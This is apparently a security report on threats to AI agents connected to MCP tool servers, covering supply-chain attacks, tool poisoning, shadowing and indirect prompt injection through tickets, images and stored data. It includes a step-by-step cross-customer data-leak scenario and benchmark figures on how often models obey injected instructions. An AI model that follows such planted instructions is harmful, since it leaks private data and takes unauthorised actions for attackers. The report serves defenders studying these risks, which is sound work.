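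Real attacks often span several entries in a threat list. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, it followed the instructions inside and used another tool to send out data from private repositories. They say no single entry in an existing framework adequately describes this attack. Their taxonomy divides it among indirect prompt injection, the chaining of harmless tools and data exfiltration. The division is reasonable, but a team could review all three entries without noticing that they can form a single attack.

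Methods tied to a protocol or an architecture also go out of date. The coalition covers the June and November 2025 versions of MCP, in which each connection is a stateful session. Requests have been self-contained since the July 2026 revision, so a team with newer servers should recheck the threats about session identifiers. A stolen access token is still as useful to an attacker as before. Shen and colleagues, who published in March 2026, describe remote connections as using HTTP with Server-Sent Events, a transport that MCP had replaced a year earlier.

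Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which is in open peer review, expands MAESTRO's seven layers to ten. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) groups the ten into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; agency, environment and execution; and governance and accountability. A threat model that refers only to "layer 4" is now ambiguous, so teams should record which version they used. STRIDE has lasted better because its categories describe properties that almost any system needs.

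There is little evidence that any of these methods helps analysts. A direct test would give several groups the same drawing, assign each group a different method, and compare the real threats they found, the false alarms and the time they took. Shen and colleagues instead evaluated MCP-38 by mapping it to two OWASP lists, one for language models and one for agents, and found that it covered every category. This result was almost guaranteed because they had used the same two lists to build the taxonomy.

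The MCP-38 paper also compares its taxonomy with five security tools. It reports that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but its results for the individual tools include only ten different threats in total. None of the tools covered indirect prompt injection or approval fatigue. Either count shows gaps in the tools, but the comparison does not show that people who use the taxonomy find more threats.

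### A rule for choosing

Because there is so little evidence about results, the choice should depend on what the team can do and what its system contains. STRIDE is a sensible starting point for almost any team because it is short, works directly from the drawing and covers conventional weaknesses that still matter. If the agent reads text from strangers and can change data or send messages, the team should add the pairing of text and actions, whatever other method it uses.

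The choice of checklist depends on the team. A small team without a security specialist can use OWASP's ten risks. A security team that reviews many servers will get more from the coalition's categories, which link to controls, and can use MCP-38 to examine one server more closely. MAESTRO is worth the extra work for an organisation that trains or hosts its own models, or runs several agents that exchange messages. A team can stop consulting lists when another one adds only new names for threats the team has already recorded.

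For the support engineer's assistant, the company could apply STRIDE to the three servers and the sandbox, trace ticket text to every tool that writes or sends, and check the results against the coalition's categories. It can skip MAESTRO as long as somebody asks the model provider how it handles layer 1 threats.

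## Threats in obtaining, installing and updating tool servers

Someone else wrote the files server on the engineer's laptop. The engineer had to find it, install it and let the assistant start it. It will receive updates, and the company will eventually stop using it. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, often without influencing the model, because a harmful local server can read the engineer's files by itself.

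### Finding a server

Engineers usually find servers through a registry, a public catalogue of packages or remote service addresses. Each entry shows a name and description that the publisher chose. An attacker can publish a harmful server under a name one letter away from a popular one, or copy a name exactly in a registry where the real owner hasn't claimed it. For example, owning a project name on GitHub, where developers share source code, doesn't reserve that name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

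Many registries do little to prevent this. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine of the 11 MCP registries the firm tried accepted its test server. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* names GitHub as an exception. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the test server as benign and says the nine registries accepted it without a security review. The test shows how easily a stranger can list a server in a registry, but it does not measure how many listed servers are malicious.

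A lookalike may be recognisable because its publisher account doesn't belong to the service it supposedly connects to, or because its published package differs from the source code it links to. The safest way to find a server is usually through a link in the service's own documentation. The files server doesn't connect to a service of this kind, so the engineer can judge it only by the maintainer's record, and an attacker can also have a good record.

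### Installing it

A package normally brings dependencies, which are other packages it needs to work. The files server might contain a few hundred lines of its own code and rely on dozens of dependencies, each with its own maintainers. Harmful code in any of them runs with the same rights as the server. Most reviews cover only the server's own source code, so they would miss it.

Some package managers also run scripts during installation, so harmful code can act before the assistant has started the server or requested a tool definition. An approval prompt in the assistant comes too late to stop it. Uninstalling the package doesn't secure a password that the script has already copied.

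A malicious tool server shows the same signs as any other malicious software, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address or a new file outside the package's folder. A team can look for these signs by first installing the server on a disposable machine that holds no real credentials. This catches careless attackers, but a package that waits a week before acting, or acts only when it finds a company's source code, would appear harmless in the test.

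### Starting it

To start a local server, the host reads a command and its arguments from a configuration file. Cantina, a security company, points to the official Python development kit, which uses these values to launch the process on the user's machine.

The entry for the files server therefore has the same power as a command that the engineer types into a terminal. Anyone who can change it can run any program with the engineer's rights, whether or not that program is a tool server. A harmful entry might show up as a server that nobody remembers adding, or as one that fails to start, in which case the command has already run by the time the host displays the error.

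People often copy these entries from a web page or add them with a single click. Under the Model Context Protocol project's security requirements for one-click installation, clients must first show the exact command in full, with all its arguments and a warning. This helps an engineer who can read the command, but it doesn't show whether the package it launches is safe.

The example agent's files server can write to any file the engineer can change, which may include the host's configuration file. A malicious ticket could lead the model to add an entry there, which would make the host run a program on the laptop the next time it starts its servers. The company should keep the configuration file out of reach of the files server and, ideally, of everything else the model can direct.

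### The OX Security and Anthropic dispute

In April 2026, OX Security claimed that the way MCP starts local servers is a systemic flaw. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how the firm's researchers found it in GPT Researcher, an application that let users add a local server by supplying a command. Any command a user entered ran on the machine hosting the application, even when no tool server started. The researchers first suspected an adapter from the agent framework LangChain, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP development kits.

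OX put the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. VentureBeat reports that the researchers found the 7,000 servers by scanning public addresses for servers with the standard input and output transport active, then extrapolated to 200,000. OX doesn't explain the calculation in its own summary.

The attack works only on machines where an outsider can supply a startup command, and none of these figures measures how many there are. Visitors to a public server can't choose what it launches if its owner fixed the configuration in advance. The 200,000 is best read as a rough guess at how widely people use the transport.

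The demonstrations are much stronger evidence. OX ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to developers. It lists ten affected products and rates the flaws in nine of them critical. At publication it marked only three of the ten as patched.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". ITPro quotes a fuller statement to OX, in which Anthropic says this is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports, citing OX, that Anthropic considers the transport a secure default and leaves developers to check their inputs. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with these adapters nine days after OX first made contact, but didn't change the design.

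The Model Context Protocol project's current security policy similarly states that a malicious local server can already execute code "by virtue of being run", and warns that the transport is not a sandbox.

Which side is right depends on who can write the configuration. Only the support engineer should be able to write it on their laptop, and Anthropic's position holds in that case. The engineer could run the same command in a terminal, so MCP gives them no new power. An attacker who can already edit the engineer's files has many other ways to run a program.

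On a hosted platform, a stranger may be able to write the configuration. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, gave a session token to visitors who hadn't logged in and let them add a local server. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. The agent platform Letta AI offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server accepted a local one when the researchers altered the request.

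Anthropic's statement about permission doesn't apply to these cases, because the owner of the machine approved nothing. The immediate fault is in the products, which passed a stranger's input to a function that launches programs. But so many developers made the same mistake that the development kits are probably partly at fault too, since they contained no warning that the input was dangerous.

In the remaining case, the agent can write the configuration itself. Windsurf is a code editor with an AI agent that could edit the file listing its MCP servers. In OX's attack, text from a website led the agent to add an entry, which ran immediately. OX says the editor didn't show the user what would change and required no further action from them. If so, the permission that Anthropic relies on was missing here too. VentureBeat reports that the related attacks on Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI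 did require some user action.

OX proposed that the kits accept only commands from a predefined list, or that developers set a flag acknowledging the danger before running any others. The firm's own work casts doubt on the list. Flowise, another platform it tested, already allowed only certain commands, but the researchers bypassed this in one step by using an option of an allowed command to run a different one. Restricting command names is a hard way to secure a mechanism meant to start whatever programs the user chooses.

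The flag would have been worth adding because a developer who has to type the word "unsafe" is more likely to ask where the command comes from, though it wouldn't stop an attacker. OX was right about the products and the missing warning, but it shouldn't have treated everyone who uses the transport as vulnerable.

### Updating it

A rug pull is a harmful change made to a tool or its server after the user has approved it. The obvious way to deliver one is through an update, as happened in September 2025 with a server called postmark-mcp. The security firm Koi, which discovered the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

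Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, he used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and his first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied an outside address on every email the server sent.

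The model could not detect the extra address, because it called the tool to send an email and received a normal result. Recipients couldn't see the address either. Koi says its monitoring software flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. An affected company could find the evidence in its email logs.

The reported dates suggest that the Postmark-MCP operation moved much faster than Koi's account, in which a tool can earn trust for months before it becomes malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first release to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives the same date for the harmful update, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates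 Koi's report to 25 September. If these dates are right, all 15 clean versions appeared within two days, and the package copied emails for about eight days before Koi published its report. That looks more like a planned impersonation than a trusted maintainer who later decided to steal emails.

The scale of the leak is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the server leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The two download figures are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week. Inferring the number of organisations from downloads is the weak step, because automated systems also download new packages. Koi calls its estimate a guess, names no confirmed victim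 and sells a product that blocks such packages.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but the copies already on people's machines kept sending emails to him. Koi advised users to uninstall the server and replace any credentials they had sent by email while it was running.

Pinning, which fixes the exact version a machine will install, would have protected people who had pinned an earlier version. Anyone who first installed the package after 17 September and pinned it would have locked in the harmful version. They needed the earlier check of starting from Postmark's own repository.

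The engineer's files server could receive the same kind of update, with one added line that sends out a copy of each document the server opens. The update could be installed without the engineer choosing to install it. Some configuration entries use a launcher that downloads and runs a package, and if the entry names no version, the launcher may fetch a newer release than the one the engineer tried.

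### Changes in code and changes in definitions

According to Koi, the harmful update to postmark-mcp changed only the server's code. The tool's name, description and input schema stayed the same, so a host that checked only for changes in tool definitions would have missed the update.

The ticket server's vendor, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, can rewrite the search tool's description on the vendor's own computers. The new text enters the model's context the next time the host fetches the tool list, and it can influence how the model uses other tools. Pinning can't prevent this because the laptop holds no package for the ticket server. The company can pin the client that connects to the server, but the tool definitions still come from the vendor.

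Pinning a local server's package usually fixes both its code and its tool definitions, because developers normally write the definitions into the code. Pinning is not enough if the server downloads its descriptions, or more code, when it starts. A team can test for this by starting the pinned server on two different days, with and without internet access, and comparing the definitions it sends.

The company can check a remote server's definitions for changes, but not its code. The ticket vendor could start storing every query, including any customer details the model put in it, without changing the search tool's definition, and the company would see nothing unusual. The company can only rely on its contract with the vendor and limit what the assistant sends.

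### Cached tool lists

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes changes in tool definitions slightly harder to track. A server's tool list now carries a lifetime in milliseconds, during which a client "MAY" treat the list as fresh, and a scope that marks the stored copy as public or private. The Python development kit sets the lifetime to zero and the scope to private by default, so a client should fetch the list again each time. According to MCP's *Caching hints*, clients can choose whether to follow these hints.

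Suppose the ticket server declares its tool list fresh for an hour, and an attacker changes a definition ten minutes later. The assistant keeps using the cached definition for the remaining 50 minutes, which delays both the effect of that change and its discovery. But tool calls still go to the server, whose code can change immediately, so during those 50 minutes the definition the engineer approved may no longer match what the server does.

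The cache can also keep a harmful definition in use after the vendor has found and removed the attacker's text, because the assistant may go on using its stored copy until the lifetime ends. The server sets that lifetime, so an attacker who controls the server could choose a long one. Clients don't have to accept that lifetime, and a sensible host would impose its own maximum.

Monitoring software needs to account for the cache too. In the example from the Model Context Protocol's Python kit, a second request for the tool list within the cached copy's lifetime never reaches the server. A checker using such a client would compare the stored copy with itself and report that nothing had changed. The kit has an option that forces a new fetch, but then the checker may see a different list from the one the model is using. The host should therefore check and record the definitions it is about to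 give the model, whether they come from the cache or the server.

The new revision keeps change notifications, which clients now opt into by type. The Model Context Protocol proposal for caching presents the cache lifetime as a supplement to these notifications. The notifications help keep an honest server's list up to date, but a malicious server can choose not to send them.

### Retiring it

Suppose the engineer replaces the files server with a better one and forgets to remove the old entry. The host may keep starting the old server every morning with the same rights, while no one follows news about its flaws. The postmark-mcp case shows that deleting a server from a registry doesn't help here. A forgotten server can also become dangerous long after people stop using it, for example if someone takes over the maintainer's account and publishes an update.

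Remote servers leave more behind, because a company may stop using a hosted server but leave it running, along with the tokens it accepts and the database account it uses. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported in December that Bitsight, a company that measures cyber risk, had found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorization controls. Some of these may be abandoned experiments, but an external scan can't show whether a server is abandoned or still in use but carelessly configured.

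A forgotten server shows up as an entry without an owner, a process that no current task needs or a token that nobody has used for months. Companies have to look for these signs because, according to Koi, MCP servers often don't appear in the security team's software inventory. VentureBeat suggests searching developers' home folders for MCP configuration files and comparing them with the running processes. Retiring a server properly means removing its entry and package, cancelling its credentials and closing any accounts that existed only for that server.

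### What surveys of public servers found

The 2025 baseline comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, in which Hasan, Li and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. They found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of those they checked for it. They also found that 66% had code smells, signs of poor design that make mistakes more likely but aren't flaws in themselves.

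*Hunt Them All*, from the security company Trend Micro, covers about ten times as many projects and uses AI agents for most of the reading. The first agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities in 19,000 open-source repositories. A second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on a different model. It accepted 438 of them (19%), which people then reviewed by hand.

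If the same share held for all 15,000, about 2,900 findings would remain after the third agent, before any human check. The first agent's total would then be about six times too high. This is a good reason to check how many findings a person confirmed when reading any large figure about MCP.

The two surveys don't show whether servers have become safer, because Hasan and colleagues report the share of servers with a problem while Trend Micro counts individual findings. They also don't measure how many people use the affected servers, and a public repository may have no users. Scans of running servers avoid that problem, but their results are also hard to compare. Bitsight found 1,000 exposed servers, fewer than the 1,800 Knostic found earlier, probably more because the scanning methods differed than because of any improvement.

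The surveys mainly help the support company judge how likely it is to install a vulnerable server. If roughly one public server in 14 has an ordinary vulnerability, a company that installs ten should expect to encounter one sooner or later. Most of these flaws are accidental. A search for vulnerabilities could miss a server like postmark-mcp, because its harmful line was valid code that did what its developer intended.

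### Controls and what they miss

The malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025) studied 17,845 MCP repositories and recommends treating servers like browser extensions, by signing and hashing them and pinning specific versions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents do. The table compares these controls with others that act at different stages.

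| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of servers | Lookalikes, and servers that nobody has reviewed | A harmful update to an approved server |
| Version pinning | Updates that nobody chose to install | Harm in the pinned version; any change on a remote server |
| Hash pinning | A package whose contents differ from the reviewed copy | Harm in the reviewed copy; code that the server downloads later |
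| Signature on a package | A copy that someone altered after the publisher signed it | Harmful code from the real publisher; a stolen signing key |
| Bill of materials | Nothing directly, but it shows which servers contain a bad dependency | Harm that nobody has reported yet |
| Hashing of tool definitions | Unnoticed changes to a name, description or schema | Code changes behind the same definition |
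| Re-approval on change | Use of a changed tool before someone has looked at it | Changes the host can't detect; approval without reading |
| ETDI | Impersonation of a tool; silent changes to its definition | Harmful code behind an unchanged definition; servers that don't adopt it |

A signature proves where a package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the package behaves well. The developer of postmark-mcp published the harmful version from his own account, so he could have signed it and the signature would have been valid. It would have helped only users who knew to expect Postmark as the signer, because they could have seen that Postmark hadn't signed it.

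Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. OX advises upgrading affected products to their latest versions, while VirusTotal advises pinning. A company can do both by pinning every server and having someone review and approve each upgrade. A waiting period helps with ordinary updates, but urgent security fixes need a quicker route. Koi exposed postmark-mcp about eight days after the harmful version appeared, so a company that waited two weeks before updating would never have installed that version.

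Pins should cover a server's dependencies as well as the server itself. Package managers can record the exact version and hash of each dependency in a lockfile, which the team stores with the configuration. A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. When researchers report a harmful package, the company can search its bills of materials instead of inspecting every laptop. The search will miss any server that nobody registered, since that server won't have a bill of materials.

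To detect changes to a tool's definition, a host can hash its name, description and full input schema when someone approves the tool. The host hashes them again whenever it loads the tool and blocks the tool if the hashes differ. The hash must cover the schema because argument descriptions can also carry harmful instructions. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol helps a little by having servers return lists in a consistent order, so a host that hashes the whole list no longer raises an alarm because two tools swapped places.

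Honest vendors edit their tool descriptions too, so the host will ask for re-approval even when nothing is wrong. If it shows the engineer two long definitions, the engineer will probably approve the change without comparing them. The host should show only the words that changed. In a larger company, one reviewer could approve the change for everyone, so engineers would see fewer prompts.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes building several of these checks into MCP through an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Providers would sign their tool definitions and give each one a version that nobody can alter, so that a client can verify who supplied a tool and notice when its definition changes. The interface would also make each tool's permissions explicit, often through OAuth, and add a policy engine that decides whether to allow a particular call.

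This would have helped against an impostor who claimed to be Postmark, as long as clients knew which identity to require. It would have done less about the added line of code, because a signed definition doesn't show what the server does when the model calls the tool. The policy engine might have blocked an email to an unexpected address if it could see the address, but the server added the address after the call had left the host.

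ETDI also depends on servers and clients adopting it. The July 2026 release announcement doesn't include it among the protocol's changes. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists server identity and signed assertions among the subjects it covers, so a common mechanism may come later. The company can already pin the files server and hash the definitions from all three servers, but neither step would reveal a change in the vendor's code.

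## Threats from the text that a running agent reads

Pinning a server keeps its code from changing, but the assistant still reads new text all day, including incoming tickets, details that customers have edited and documents that the engineer downloads. Any of this text, or the tool definitions that the servers supply, can lead the model to misuse a tool that works as its developer intended.

### Poisoned tool definitions

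In tool poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction in a tool definition. Anyone who controls the server can do this, including someone who has broken into the vendor's systems. They can also add the instruction after the engineer has approved the tool, which is called a rug pull. The model receives the definition before it chooses its first tool, and usually again each time it produces an output while the server stays connected.

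A poisoned tool can cause harm without being run. Suppose the definition of a tool that lists folders includes a requirement to read the engineer's login keys first. The model may then open the keys with the ordinary file-reading tool, whose own definition has nothing wrong with it.

Poisoned tool descriptions work because the model is supposed to follow tool definitions. An honest description might instruct the model to get a customer number from a lookup tool before searching, because the search requires one. A poisoned description has much the same form. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies three parts of an effective one: a condition for acting, the harmful action and a plausible reason for it. A reviewer should therefore question any description that gives rules for other tools or justifies an unrelated step as a security check.

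An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's input schema. An argument called "notes" could have a description that leads the model to fill it with customer records from the context. The poisoned tool's own server then receives the records in what looks like a normal call. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of 25 attack types, separates descriptions that cause unnecessary calls from those that change the values a user supplied.

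The engineer may never see the text that the agent reads. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* warns that a tool's name and user-facing summary can stay the same while the metadata that guides the model changes. If people are to review tools, the host has to show them what the model receives.

### Shadowing

In shadowing, one server's tool definition changes how the model uses another server's tool. The attacker writes the definition on a server they control, and the model reads it alongside the definitions from every other server. The harm then comes from a tool the company trusts.

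For example, the files server's maintainer could edit the description of the tool that saves documents to include a rule about updating customer records. When the engineer asks the assistant to correct a customer's phone number, the model might also change the customer's email address to one the maintainer owns. The log would show two calls to the company's own database server and none to the files server, so an investigator would probably start with the wrong server.

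Text from the files server can lead the agent to write to the database if that text shares a context with the database's write tool, even if the files server has no access to the database.

### Tool results and stored content

An attacker who doesn't control a server can still write text that an uncompromised server returns. In the example, this includes tickets, downloaded documents and the database fields that customers fill in. The model reads this text after calling a tool, often halfway through a task. Instructions in the text can then lead the model to misuse any other connected tool.

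An instruction hidden in stored data may go unread for a long time. A customer could put one in the company-name field of their profile, and the model might first read it a month later, when an engineer asks for a list of expiring licences. By then, nobody is likely to connect the odd result with the customer's edit. The text also stays in the record until someone removes it, so it can affect many tasks.

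Images can also carry malicious instructions, because a model can read the words in a screenshot. Customers often attach screenshots to tickets, and a filter that checks only text will miss any instructions in them. Error messages are tool results too, and in code-execution mode they can alter the next script the model writes.

A team that has tested one of these routes can't assume the others behave the same way. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool definitions. Against one small model, Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, the moved texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for definitions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result influences the model more because it is the newest text in the context, while a definition sits among many others and needs a condition that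 makes it relevant.

### Why connections matter more than single servers

With *n* servers in one context, text from each server can influence calls to the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) directed routes. The example agent has three servers and therefore six routes:

| Text from | Tool misused | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Files server | Ticket server's reply tool | A downloaded document leads the model to send source code to a customer |
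| Files server | Database server's write tool | A poisoned definition changes the value in an update |
| Ticket server | Files server's read tool | A ticket leads the model to open a file of passwords |
| Ticket server | Database server's read tool | A ticket leads the model to look up another customer |
| Database server | Files server's save tool | Text in a customer's profile leads the model to overwrite a document |
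| Database server | Ticket server's reply tool | Text in a customer's profile leads the model to send out internal notes |

An agent with 12 servers has 132 routes, and connecting a thirteenth adds 24 more, an increase of almost a fifth. A team that reviews only the new server does not review these added routes.

Many of the possible routes that the formula counts are harmless. For example, a server that only converts units gives an attacker little to misuse. The formula also leaves out routes within a single server, which matter when one server holds both public and private material. Including them gives *n*² routes, or 9 for the example.

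A vulnerability in one server can do more damage when the agent also uses another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that the security firm Cyata found three vulnerabilities in Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control system. An attacker could trigger them through a malicious project file or web page that the assistant read. The server didn't properly check which folder it was working in. Through the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or load private ones into the model's context. If the agent also had a files server, the attacker could run code by using that server to write settings that made Git start a program.

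Anthropic released fixes for the vulnerabilities in its Git MCP server in December 2025. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool. Microsoft also warns that when an agent can both browse the web and reach privileged programs on the same machine, the machine's internal address no longer works as a trust boundary, because a web page can reach those programs through the agent.

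### From a ticket to another customer's records

The route from the ticket server to the database server becomes a data leak when the model also has a way to send the data out. One such attack on the example agent would go as follows:

1. A customer opens a ticket about a failed login. They add text that presents another company's account details as something the support team needs to include in its answer.
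2. The engineer asks the assistant to deal with the newest ticket. The model calls the search tool, and the ticket enters the context.
3. The model requests the customer's record and the other company's record. The database server returns both, because the assistant's account can read any customer.
4. The model writes a reply that contains details from both records and calls the reply tool.
5. The ticket server delivers the reply to the customer who wrote the ticket.

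Every call in this sequence is valid. The attacker has no password, and no program has malfunctioned. Removing write permission from the database account would not stop the attack, because it only reads from the database. A list of approved recipients would not stop it either, because the attacker is the reply's legitimate recipient.

Errico and colleagues describe the general pattern as one system supplying the instruction, another holding the data and a third sending the data out. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In the example, two servers are enough because the ticket server both supplies the instruction and provides the way to send the data out.

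If the host logs tool calls, the log will clearly show that the assistant read a record belonging to someone other than the ticket's author, then sent a reply. Software can check for this by comparing customer numbers, without judging whether the ticket's wording is suspicious.

### Demonstrations on GitHub, Supabase and Azure DevOps

In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on GitHub's MCP server. Text in a public issue (a bug report or request on a project's page) led an agent to read a private repository and leak its contents through a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. In the Supabase attack, an outsider's text in support tickets also led to a leak of private data.

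The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a 2026 case involving Microsoft's official server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects. Researchers at Manifold Security hid text in the description of a pull request by putting it in a kind of comment that browsers don't display. The server passed the full description to the agent, including the comment.

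In Manifold's test, a reviewer asked an agent to check the pull request. The hidden text led the agent to start an automated job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page there and post the page as a comment on the pull request. The attacker couldn't open the wiki but could read the comment. Both GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code carried out the attack.

Microsoft's server already marked text from wiki pages and build logs as untrusted before passing it to the model, but the tool that returned pull requests did not mark their text. The Hacker News found the same gap in the source code on 21 July 2026, when no fixed release was available.

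The attack works only if the attacker can write a pull request, the reviewer has wider access than the attacker, and the agent can call tools without asking. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker already needs write access to a project, and advised customers to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. The need for write access does narrow the group of possible attackers, mostly to colleagues and contractors. The advice to review changes is weak when the web page hides the text from the person reviewing it.

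No public report describes anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests. The GitHub and Supabase cases were demonstrations too. They show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often criminals try them.

In each of the GitHub and Azure DevOps cases, a single server gave the agent both the untrusted text and the private data. Connecting fewer servers is therefore not enough to make a company safe if the remaining ones have broad access.

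### How often models follow the text

Wang and colleagues produced the main measurement of tool poisoning from 2025. They added one poisoned definition at a time to the real tool lists of 45 live MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. They then gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tool it tried to call. An attack succeeded if the model tried to call a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. Language models helped write the 1,348 test cases, and people checked them.

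Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3%. Models rarely recognised an attack and refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction.

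Poisoned tool definitions meant to change an argument in a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email, worked 46.7% of the time. Those meant to make the model call an unrelated tool worked 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool, and 26.7% when that tool was presented as a background check. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the call itself still fits the request.

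They also found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32b raised its attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which also tested mostly 2025 models, found the same pattern and reported rates above 89% for its five most capable models. Attacks on a weaker model may fail because it can't follow the attacker's instructions properly.

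This pattern doesn't hold for Anthropic's latest models. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents). Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of tests, Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Sonnet 5 in 1.9%, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Since the newer models are also more capable, training against such attacks has probably begun to outweigh the danger of following instructions too well.

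Across all 18 models, tool poisoning still succeeded in 27.2% of 5,359 tests. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a company that switches to a cheaper one may lose most of its protection. Even the 0.4% needs some caution, because each model faced at most 540 combinations of scenario and framework, which makes the figure about two successes. An attacker who can send tickets every day gets many more than 540 attempts.

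*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Across eight kinds of attack, the average success rate was 0 to 18 percentage points lower for the newer models. In one attack that relied on a misleading description, the rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4. Two attacks that relied mainly on the presence of a malicious tool still worked at least 94% of the time on average.

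These studies define success differently, so their rates don't form a trend. Wang and colleagues count a harmful request as a success, even though a host might block it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) is stricter and counts an attack only if the record of the run links the attacker's input to an actual leak or unauthorised action. In 2,579 runs on four models, attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time through tool definitions, 34.5% through malicious servers and 38.7% through images. On these figures, the screenshots that customers attach to tickets deserve at least as much attention as tool definitions.

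### Filters

A filter examines text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Some filters search for suspicious phrases, while others use a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. *MCPSecBench* (2025) divides existing protections into scans that run before a server starts and checks that run while the agent works. A scan of the files server before installation could find a poisoned definition, but not an instruction in a ticket written after the scan.

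*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested a classifier on tool results in a small pilot. Without the classifier, attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with direct tool calling and 9.3% of 108 runs in code-execution mode. The classifier roughly halved both rates, preventing only about eight successful attacks in the first mode and five in the second. It blocked none of 343 harmless calls, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%.

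The same person wrote the attacks and the defence, and only one style of attack worked. The pilot therefore gives little idea of how the classifier would perform against someone who keeps rewriting a ticket until it gets through. Customers can easily do this, because each reply shows them whether the last version worked.

Public competitions give a better idea of what persistent attackers can do, although they test models and agents more than separate filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which participants wrote attacks aimed at 41 harmful behaviours. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. The final set contains 2,679 attacks, an average of seven per combination, though some combinations had none.

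The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the security company Gray Swan has run this type of competition repeatedly, including in June, July and August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its partners. Model developers evidently still expect people to find new attacks.

Filters are worth having where false alarms do little harm, since they stop copied attacks and give the security team something to investigate. A blocked ticket should go to a person, because an honest customer may paste in a log that looks like a list of commands. The company shouldn't give the assistant wider access just because it has a filter.

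### Marking untrusted text

Another defence leaves the text in place but marks it as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. The server puts markers around text from outsiders, and the model's instructions forbid following any orders found between them. This adds little overhead and removes no tools, so the assistant stays as useful as before.

The markers work only if the model respects them, and models differ in this. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which the same kind of prompt-based defence helped with some models and made matters worse with others. They attributed 73% to 86% of the effect to the defence's added wording rather than its structure. A team that changes its model should therefore test its markers again.

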